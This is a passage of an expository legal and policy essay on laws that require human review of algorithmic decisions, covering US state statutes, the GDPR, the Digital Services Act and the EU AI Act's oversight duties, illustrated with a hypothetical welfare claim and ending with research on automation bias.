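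Washington's wording is weaker than Canada's. A decision can be "subject to" review even if a machine made it, so the law doesn't clearly reserve the decision to a person. The Washington State Legislature defines review or oversight as meaningful if the people who carry it out have had the prescribed training and have authority to alter the decision. An agency could prove both with a training record and a job description. The section list in the Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020) shows that the same chapter of the state code also requires an accountability report and testing, but these concern the technology more than the reviewer's work on a case.

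Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* criticises the definition for letting a government use the technology to deny people basic services as long as a trained person has the power to overturn the result. The definition doesn't require that person to have used the power, or to have had enough information to know when to use it.

More recent state laws reserve decisions to members of a profession. Unions or professional associations support much of this legislation, which Khan (2026) surveys in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Rhode Island now allows AI to support mental healthcare but not to replace therapeutic functions. A stricter 2025 Texas law prohibits the use of algorithms in denying healthcare benefits, much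 as France in 1978 barred judges from relying on automated profiles.

Other states were less specific about the human role. Virginia's 2025 law on critical criminal justice decisions requires "human involvement", which Khan counts among the most minimal versions of the idea. In the same year, Kentucky made human review in the public sector depend on the level of risk or type of use, an approach closer to Canada's.

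Unlike the Washington facial recognition law, a law that requires a physician names a profession, so an insurer can't comply by giving a clerk the short course that would make her a trained reviewer. A physician also has knowledge that doesn't come from the insurer or its software. To show compliance, the insurer would at least need a record of which physician reviewed each denial. Such a record is good evidence that a physician took part, but not that she read the patient's chart.

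Several bills, which had not become law when Khan wrote in August 2026, describe the protected work in more detail. One in Illinois would bar AI from nursing tasks such as assessments, care plans and decisions to admit or discharge a patient. A federal bill would let healthcare workers override a system's output when they judge, as professionals, that this is best for the patient. A Washington State bill would prohibit disciplining students based on predictions or scores unless a person had investigated independently and considered the context.

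A California employment bill has the strictest evidence requirement. An employer could use an algorithmic recommendation only to assist with decisions such as hiring or firing, and a human reviewer would have to corroborate it independently and compile her own evidence about the worker. An inspector could check the file for that evidence. If the file held only the recommendation, the employer would have failed to comply, however senior the person who signed. Compliance would take time, because the reviewer would have to repeat some of the work the software was meant to save.

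Khan also describes bills under which any human review, for example of a healthcare document, exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI. Like the Dutch court's reading of the GDPR in the Uber case, these bills give businesses a reason to add a cursory review.

### Five minutes and a score

Suppose the welfare official has full legal authority to decide claims. Her agency gives her five minutes for each one, but her screen shows only the model's score. The employer's letter is in a system she can't open. She could grant the woman's claim, but she has no reason to, since she doesn't know that the payroll register is out of date. More time wouldn't help her if she could still see only the score.

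Under the wording of Canada's 2023 text, the agency might well comply even at Level III, because a human makes the final decision and her click could count as an intervention point if the agency built the process around it. If Washington's definition of meaningful review applied to welfare scores, her review would meet it as long as she had the right training. A law that only gave her the right to override the model would add nothing, because she already has that right.

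The arrangement would fail other rules. The official can't review a recommendation "for accuracy", as the Canadian draft proposed, without seeing any of the facts behind it. She also can't compile her own evidence, as the California bill would require of an employer's reviewer. Administrative law may also help the claimant. If the benefits act requires the official to consider the claimant's circumstances, a court could find that the official hadn't considered the letter and send the claim back. But the claimant would have to find out what had been on the official's screen, and then bring a case while she had no income.

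When the law reserves the decision to an official, the agency can't lawfully instruct her to follow the model in every case, at least where the statute gives her real discretion. It also can't defend a refusal by pointing out that the software recommended it. The woman knows that someone has the power to grant her claim. If the official learns about the letter, perhaps because the woman telephones, the official can act on it at once without asking anyone to change the model.

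The agency still controls most of what determines whether she will use that power. It designs the screen, sets the number of files per hour and decides whether an override counts for or against her in an appraisal. Lawmakers can regulate these things. Another California bill, on critical infrastructure, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. According to Khan, an earlier version also prohibited companies from designing systems or using performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations.

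## Rights to human review after the decision

An official who has five minutes for every claim spends much of her day on claims that nobody would dispute. A legislature can instead let the machine decide first and give the affected person a right to a human reviewer. Under such a law, the welfare agency's software could refuse the woman's claim, and no official would read her file unless she objected. If she did, a reviewer could spend half an hour on it, because the agency would save time on undisputed claims.

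### The European and British safeguards

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions. It applies when an organisation makes a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or because the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must then let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) describes this as human involvement "only on request", in contrast to the human in the loop whom Article 22(1) otherwise requires.

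Each part of the right depends on the others. If the woman could express her view but not reach a person, she might upload her employer's letter to a system that can't process it. If she could reach a person but not contest the refusal, that person might sympathize with her, but she might still get no money.

In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery platform, €2.6 million over the algorithms it used to manage its riders. Foodinho's automated decisions fell under the contract exception, but the authority found that the company hadn't taken the measures that Article 22(3) requires. The fine also covered other violations, so its size doesn't show how seriously the authority took this one.

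A welfare agency would normally rely on a law that authorises automated refusals, and Article 22(3) doesn't cover that exception. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Lazcoz and de Hert note that Article 22 doesn't specify them and that member states have taken different approaches. Recital 71 mentions human intervention and a right to challenge the decision, but a recital only guides interpretation, so the woman would mainly have to look at her own country's law.

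The United Kingdom's Article 22C, which Parliament added in 2025, doesn't have this gap, because it covers decisions under a statute as well as those under a contract. An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by machine must give the person information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards matter more in Britain than in the EU, because the 2025 Act largely confined the restriction on solely automated decisions to those that use sensitive data. A British organisation may fully automate most other decisions if it provides the safeguards.

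Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives people a similar right against online platforms. People have at least six months to complain, free of charge, if a platform removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. They can complain whether a machine or a moderator made the original decision.

Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform might, for example, let software draft thousands of answers while one qualified employee supervises. The ban on solely automated decisions suggests that the employee must do something about each complaint, but Article 20(6) doesn't specify how much.

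### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute in the United States in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect. According to a note by the law firm Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement drops the annual impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It relies more on giving people information and a chance to object.

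The governor signed the replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits, but not to content moderation. If automated technology "materially influences" a decision that goes against someone, that person may ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration.

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that an organisation can't avoid this duty by having an official approve each output. The Colorado act applies whenever the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a reviewer does just enough to count as involved.

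It is hard to prove that a tool's output affected a decision when a person also looked at the case. In an interim draft of its rules in October 2026, the Colorado Department of Law proposed to presume that the tool materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw its score or recommendation and the decision matches it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*. The organisation could try to rebut this presumption.

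In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. He is right that agreement alone doesn't prove influence. But the organisation has the logs and the reviewer's notes, while the applicant has only a letter, so there is a good case for making the organisation produce the evidence. If it can't, it must explain and review the decision, but it may still use the tool.

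Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is stricter than the one in Washington State's facial recognition law, which requires only training and authority. In Colorado, the reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence", have enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not "default to the system output". Even a senior official who sees only a score would not meet this definition.

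Crenshaw complains that the draft rules on human review go further than the statute, which he says requires only a trained individual with authority to override the decision. His account omits the statutory duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the tool, but the department's August draft did add requirements. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the reviewer would, where feasible, have to be independent of the original decision-maker, not work under that person, and be able to conduct the review without the tool's help.

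Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at a hearing in October asked whether a review should be judged by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. Whether the outcome changes would be a poor test of a single review, because the original decision may have been correct.

An organisation must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and someone who doesn't get a review can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix it before taking action. For the first fiscal year, the legislature budgeted for 0.4 of an extra full-time post to implement the act.

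The department adopted final rules in November 2026, which may differ from the drafts. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI, an AI company challenging the act in federal court, then had 28 days to ask the court to block it. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on such a request. Organisations must comply from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later.

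### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

Governments beyond Europe and the United States have also endorsed some version of this right. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 study, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay among the endorsers, and finds that together the endorsers have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. But many of the endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which people generally can't enforce in court. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses whether a right to a human decision is becoming an international human right, and acknowledges that such claims are controversial.

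The 2026 study distinguishes three rights: to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of machine decisions and have a human decide, and to exclude machines entirely from certain decisions. Article 22(3) and the Colorado act let people contest decisions. France's 1978 rule for the courts comes close to exclusion.

California's new privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, give people a right to opt out, but a business can avoid it by offering an appeal to a human reviewer, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. Replacing one right with the other matters because people must use them at different times. To opt out, the woman must choose before she knows what the model will recommend, when she has no reason to suspect that the payroll register is out of date. A human decision might also take longer. If she can contest the result, she can accept a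 quick approval and object only to a refusal. But she then has to argue against a decision the agency has already made, perhaps while she has no income. Excluding the machine would protect her without her having to do anything.

The study also warns that people can't always tell a human decision from an AI decision. This also affects the right to contest a decision. A person may review a complaint by reading only an AI-written summary of it. If the summary leaves out the employer's letter, the reviewer misses it, as the model did.

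### How many errors complaints can correct

Suppose the agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are wrongful refusals. Of the people wrongly refused, 10% complain, and reviewers uphold 60% of their complaints. The agency then corrects

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60 errors.

Suppose 10,000 automated decisions include 1,000 errors, and 10% of the people affected by those errors complain. If reviewers correct 60 of these 100 errors, 940 remain, and the error rate falls from 10% to 9.4%. Reviewers who upheld every justified complaint would still correct only 100 errors, because the other 900 people never asked for review. If 30% complained, the original reviewers would correct 180 errors at the same 60% rate.

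If 80 people also complain about correct refusals, and reviewers reject all of those complaints, the reviewers read 180 files in total. At half an hour each, this takes 90 hours. Alternatively, an official could spend five minutes on each of the 10,000 files. Assume that she catches 10% of the errors, like the hurried official in the earlier example, and overturns no correct decisions.

| | Review on request | Review of every case |
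|---|---|---|
| Files read | 180 | 10,000 |
| Minutes per file | 30 | 5 |
| Staff hours | 90 | 833 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 100 |
| Errors left | 940 | 900 |

Under these assumptions, review on request corrects more than five times as many errors per hour as reviewing every case. It focuses on disputed cases, and more than half of the complaints (100 of 180) come from people who were wrongly refused, while only a tenth of all decisions are wrong. The reviewer also learns facts from the person that may not be in the file, such as an innocent explanation for a suspicious payment. But reviewing every case corrects more errors in total, even with a hurried official, and would do so as long as she caught more than 6% of them.

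The results also depend on who complains. Suppose a third of the 1,000 people have help from an adviser and 20% of them complain, while only 5% of the others do. The total is still about 100 complaints, but two-thirds come from people who had help. People who are ill or struggle with official letters may be the least likely to object, and some of them may need the money most. Review on request can therefore reduce the number of errors while people who are worse off bear a larger share of the errors that remain.

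An agency that judges its software by complaints might report an error rate of 0.6%, based on 60 successful complaints in 10,000 decisions, when the real rate is 10%. It would also hear nothing about claims that the software wrongly approved.

Published figures on complaints would help outsiders see how often people use a right and how often they succeed. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the number of complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Colorado's act requires the attorney general to report each year on enforcement actions and the time organisations were given to fix violations, but not to count review requests or reversals.

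### What the reviewer and the claimant need

A right to contest a refusal isn't much use to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. If the agency tells the woman only that an automated system assessed her claim, she might send proof of her address or savings. If it tells her that the payroll register shows a current wage, she will know to send the employer's letter.

The Colorado act requires a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) added the principal reasons for the outcome and any factor that led to an automatic denial. In one of its examples, an applicant for help with home-buying costs learns that her income is above the programme's $75,000 limit. If she earns less than that, she knows what to dispute. When the reason is missing information, the organisation would have to tell the applicant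 what it needs.

The reviewer must then be able to consider new evidence. Under the August draft, an organisation could ignore additional information until the person requested human review. This could be harsh on a claimant who posted the missing letter the agency had asked for but got no response because she hadn't used the right form.

Correcting the data will sometimes be enough. If the agency removes the outdated wage from the woman's record and reruns the model, it may approve her claim. But the Colorado act doesn't require organisations to correct predictions or scores. A person whose data are accurate but whose risk score is misleading needs a reviewer who can look at her circumstances and disagree with the score.

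Delay can make a successful complaint less useful, since someone who goes a month without income may fall behind on rent. According to the National Law Review, Colorado's October draft would require organisations to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they correct the data. Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not require such a pause.

The reviewer also needs the power to replace the decision. Colorado's definition gives the reviewer authority to "approve, modify, or override" it. If the reviewer could only send the woman's claim back for reassessment, the model would compare it with the same payroll register, find the same wage and recommend refusal again.

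## Duties to design and staff systems for supervision

A reviewer who grants the woman's claim corrects one refusal, but the payroll register is still out of date, and the model will recommend refusing the next person who lost a job two months ago. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act can help with problems like this, which affect many decisions, by requiring the organisation that builds a high-risk system to make effective supervision possible. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to find people who can supervise it.

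The Act calls the builder the "provider" and the user the "deployer". The welfare agency trained its own model, so it would be both. If it had bought the model from a software firm, the firm would have to comply with Article 14 and the agency with Article 26.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU safety law covers that product and requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

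A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in fields including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They include determining who is eligible for benefits, according to *EU AI Act Article 26*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

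Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they pose no significant risk of harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a system may qualify if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and doesn't need an authority's approval first, but it must document its reasoning and register the system.

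Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the Act because an official may follow the output of a supposedly minor tool too readily, but Article 14 does not apply once the provider has classified the tool as not high-risk. They suggest that providers be required to consider the Act's safeguard against automation bias before they use an exemption.

The gap is smaller for many decisions about people, because a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles them. The welfare model uses personal data to evaluate claimants, so the agency probably couldn't claim an exemption. Software that only sorts attachments into letters and payslips might qualify. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, but they were still in draft in July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

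The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which leaves out some simpler software. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system is unlikely to count as AI under this definition. If they are right, a credit score can be an automated decision under the GDPR even though Article 14 does not apply to the system that produced it.

### What the provider must build in

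Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a software firm could display which register entry led to a recommendation and the date of that entry's last update. It could also instruct the agency to telephone the employer if the entry is more than a month old.

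The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| The overseer must be able to | At the welfare agency |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the payroll register can be out of date and can see if refusals jump among people who recently lost their jobs |
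| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | The screen reminds her that the model has not processed the attachments |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a risk score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance that the claim is invalid |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant the claim after reading the employer's letter |
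| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | She can halt the model while someone checks the register |

The stop button, or a similar procedure, must halt the system "in a safe state". In a factory, this might mean that a robot arm stops moving. A safe state is less obvious for a welfare model. If halting the model also halts payments, claimants who were due money that week will go without. The provider would need to arrange for approved payments to continue and for new claims to go to staff.

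Providers must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details will vary. Still, where an official sees only a score, Article 14 is probably stricter than Washington State's facial recognition law. She would struggle to interpret the score correctly or notice a problem with it, so the provider would find it hard to show that she could oversee the system effectively.

### Two people for a face match

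Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by checking them against a database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. If a camera system matches a passer-by's face to a photograph on a watchlist, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

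Suppose two people check each match, and each wrongly confirms one in ten false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only one false match in a hundred. But they may be looking at the same blurred image, and a face that fools one could easily fool the other. In the worst case, the second person adds nothing and one false match in ten still gets through. Requiring *separate* verification helps because the second person can't just follow the first, but a poor image can still mislead them both.

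EU or national lawmakers can remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Police remain subject to a weaker rule in the Act, which forbids them to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a remote biometric identification system. One officer's involvement might be enough to satisfy this rule, which raises the same difficulties as the word "solely" in the GDPR.

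### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers may organise their own resources as they choose when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Melanie Fink's commentary on Article 14, as Leiden University describes it, organises the requirements for effective oversight around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The provider can do a lot to help the overseer understand the system, but the overseer's authority and working environment depend mostly on the agency. For example, a software firm can design an excellent screen but can't stop the agency from giving an official forty files an hour.

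It is uncertain whether Article 26 prevents this. "Necessary support" could well include enough time to read a file, but the article sets no limit on workload, and the agency would cite its freedom to organise its staff.

The deployer also has duties that concern the system rather than the overseer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control the data. If the agency runs the payroll register, it would struggle to defend using two-month-old wages to decide who has an income now. If a tax authority runs the register, the agency may control only whether to use it.

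The agency must also monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This could protect thousands of claimants who never complain. The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An appeal can take longer than that, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months might destroy evidence the claimant needs. The Act requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which is an argument for keeping the logs longer.

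### Supervising a system without deciding claims

The overseer does not have to be the person who legally decides the woman's claim. If other law allowed it, the agency could let the model decide claims automatically and have someone monitor the results across all claims. Under Canada's directive, by contrast, a person must make the final decision on each case if the system is at Level III or above.

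An official who sees only a few claims may find each refusal reasonable, while an overseer who watches the whole system can see that refusals have jumped. But the overseer may miss an isolated error, such as a wage that belongs to someone else with the same name, because one extra refusal hardly changes the figures.

Article 26 requires the agency to tell the woman that she is subject to a high-risk system, but Article 14 doesn't give her a right to have the overseer read her file. She would need a right of review or appeal under another law to have someone reconsider her case.

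An agency may also make its caseworkers the overseers. Article 14 provides for this when it refers to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. A caseworker could then be both the legal decision-maker under a benefits act and the overseer under the AI Act. The two tasks would still differ, because she might decide each claim carefully without ever checking whether the model has become less reliable.

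Compliance with the AI Act also doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. In a joint opinion of 2021, two EU data protection bodies suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can remain automated even if the provider and deployer do everything that Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require. They rely on SCHUFA, where the Court of Justice considered how far a credit score determined the lender's decision. The two positions are compatible if the answer depends on what the overseer does. If a caseworker reads the file, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but a supervisor who watches weekly refusal rates has no part in the individual decision.

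### Awareness of automation bias

The Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias (a systematic error in human thinking). The reference was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. A European Parliament opinion mentioned experiments and warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final preamble does not include this explanation. The legislative history also contains no explanation of why the Act leaves out other biases, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs.

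Only the provider has an express duty to enable awareness of automation bias. Yet the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and Laux and Ruschemeier cite psychological research linking it to workload, training and accountability as well as system design. They therefore read Article 26 together with Article 14. On this reading, deployers should also have to make staff aware of the bias, as far as the deployers control its causes, because overseers need competence, training and support and the Act treats the bias as a serious risk to oversight. This reading is sensible, and Laux and Ruschemeier call it plausible. But Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, so a deployer could argue that the legislature chose to put this duty on providers alone.

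Awareness of automation bias also doesn't guarantee its absence. An official can finish a course on it and still click "refuse" when tired, without opening the letter. If the agency halves her workload, she may read more letters even if she knows nothing about the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat their duty as mere notification, with a paragraph in the manual or a message on the screen. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and a provider that never checks whether its warnings work can't know whether it has achieved effective oversight.

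Their argument is persuasive about the article's purpose, but the wording supports it less. The provider must "enable" people to remain aware of a tendency, which is much weaker than a duty to reduce how often they give in to it.

A warning can also make people too suspicious of the system. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. An official who follows every recommendation makes 50 errors. After a strong warning, she corrects 20 of the wrong refusals but also overturns 40 correct ones. She now makes 70 errors, including 30 she missed and 40 new ones.

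The total doesn't settle whether the warning was a mistake. Twenty more people receive money they are entitled to, while 40 receive money they aren't entitled to. A government might well accept that exchange if it thinks leaving someone without an income is much worse than an overpayment. In hiring, however, an overseer who wrongly rejects a recommended candidate may harm that candidate's rights. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's concern with only this bias might be justified as a choice to tolerate human error as long as decision-making power doesn't shift to the machine, but they would prefer the law to deal with all the relevant biases.

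### How to prove a failure of oversight

A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine. To impose one over automation bias, an authority would need evidence that the provider had failed to enable awareness of that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect awareness to be harder to establish than other states of mind that courts assess, such as intent in criminal law.

Laux and Ruschemeier consider treating automation bias as evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. But one bad decision rarely proves bias. The official may have refused the woman's claim because she trusted the model too much, or because she read the letter and thought it was forged. It takes many decisions to tell these explanations apart, and Laux and Ruschemeier think experimental re-enactments would probably cost too much. Standardised tests might become available, but psychologists still dispute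 how well a comparable test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

An agency that handles thousands of similar claims could probably run a simple experiment. It might take 200 old claims in which a genuine letter contradicts the register, and assign officials at random to decide them with or without the model's recommendation. If officials who saw the recommendation wrongly refused 60 and the others wrongly refused 10, that would be strong evidence that the recommendation was causing wrongful refusals. It would not prove what happened in the woman's case, but an authority assessing whether the agency's oversight was effective would not need that proof.

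For now, Laux and Ruschemeier regard expert testimony as the only viable method. A psychologist could examine the instructions that overseers received and check time stamps for signs of inattention. This requires good records, so the Act's separate documentation and logging requirements also matter for oversight.

The experiment also assumes that everyone can agree on the right answer. Whether the woman has a job is a question of fact, but fairness is often harder to establish. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The provider has specified that the selection rate for women should be at least 80% of the rate for men. Here it is 75% (0.30 / 0.40), so the system fails that standard, though one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably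 consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law would not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she accepts the list, no one can tell from the 75% figure alone whether she deferred to the machine or used her own judgement.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise says that it is challenging to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that compliance testing is likely to be complex.

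### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed most of them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates apply to Articles 14 and 26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the later dates for public authorities and large IT systems.

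| High-risk systems | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |
| Components of certain large EU IT systems | 31 December 2030 |

A welfare agency that already uses its model may therefore have until August 2030. The amended Act also allows the Commission to limit the oversight duties for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027.

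According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce some other parts of the Act since August 2026, including its prohibitions and transparency rules. The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so no authority has had to decide under them whether an overseer had enough support or whether a warning on a screen was sufficient. In the meantime, the GDPR and national administrative law still apply to the agency.

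FEDIL, an industry federation, says the delay is meant to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement begins. Harmonised standards turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that if a provider follows one of these standards, its system is legally presumed to comply once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

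The standard on oversight is still a draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as prEN 18229-3 and says it contains terminology, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write these standards, announced in October that they would speed up work on AI by skipping the final formal vote if a public enquiry had a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, it may be published unchanged even if a psychologist objects during the enquiry that its training requirements don't reduce automation bias.

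Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers would have to update their measures as the evidence changes. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the most thorough approach, but they doubt the EU would want to require such expensive tests for every high-risk system. A cheaper option is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

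Ideally they would apply this to deployers too, but the draft is mainly for providers. The presumption of compliance covers only Articles 9 to 15, according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, so it does not extend to Article 26. A software firm could follow the oversight standard in full and sell its model to the welfare agency, but the agency would still have to work out how many files an hour an official can properly oversee.

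## Automation bias: what it is and when it occurs

Even an official who reviews only ten files an hour might refuse the woman's claim because the model recommended refusal. Automation bias is a problem for all four legal approaches, not only the AI Act, because each relies on a person to notice the machine's mistakes.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendation, or on its failure to give one, when other available information should lead a person to act differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

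Someone who follows a wrong recommendation makes an *error of commission*. The official would make one if she followed the model's advice and refused the woman's claim despite the employer's letter in the file. Someone who misses a problem because the system gave no warning makes an *error of omission*. Suppose another claimant has uploaded a payslip from a new job. The model doesn't process attachments, so it raises no flag, and the official approves the claim without opening the payslip. These errors are harder for an agency to discover because someone who receives money by mistake probably won't complain.

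Some researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. A study that finds no automation bias in their sense may still have found that people overlook what the system fails to detect.

Complacency more often means monitoring a system poorly because one expects it to work. For example, an official who is supposed to watch the weekly refusal rates might answer telephone calls instead. Automation bias can also affect an official who is looking straight at the recommendation and the letter.

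Anchoring is the tendency of later estimates to drift towards the first number someone receives, whether it comes from a person or a machine. If a colleague guesses that a claimant earns €1,500 a month, the official's own estimate will tend to move towards €1,500. A risk score can have the same effect, so an experiment must compare automated advice with human advice to show that automation makes a difference.

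People can also trust a system too little. In what is called algorithm aversion, people who have seen a system make mistakes prefer human judgement even when the system is known to be more accurate. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often cause disuse. The welfare official might start overturning correct refusals after the model's errors have embarrassed her a few times.

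### From control rooms to cockpits

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the underlying problem. Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the tasks they can't automate, along with the exhausting work of monitoring the rest. The operator no longer practises the skills she would need in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training than before, because they must be ready for rare but crucial interventions. An official who once decided every claim herself and now only confirms the model's refusals may similarly lose her skill at judging claims.

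The best-known early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up in more detail.

Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge moved into a red zone. Half had help from the computer. The researchers told this group that the computer could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the computer failed to flag six that required a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

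Students with the computer missed an average of 41% of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed an average of 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They could have avoided all of these errors by looking at another part of the screen.

The group with the computer still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the computer was right about the other 88 events. The experiment therefore demonstrates automation bias but doesn't show that people would be better off without the aid.

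On average, the students estimated that the computer's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. It seems that people can follow a system too readily even while underestimating its accuracy, perhaps because checking takes effort.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

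In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. They argued that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with monitoring. Both problems occurred in experts as well as novices.

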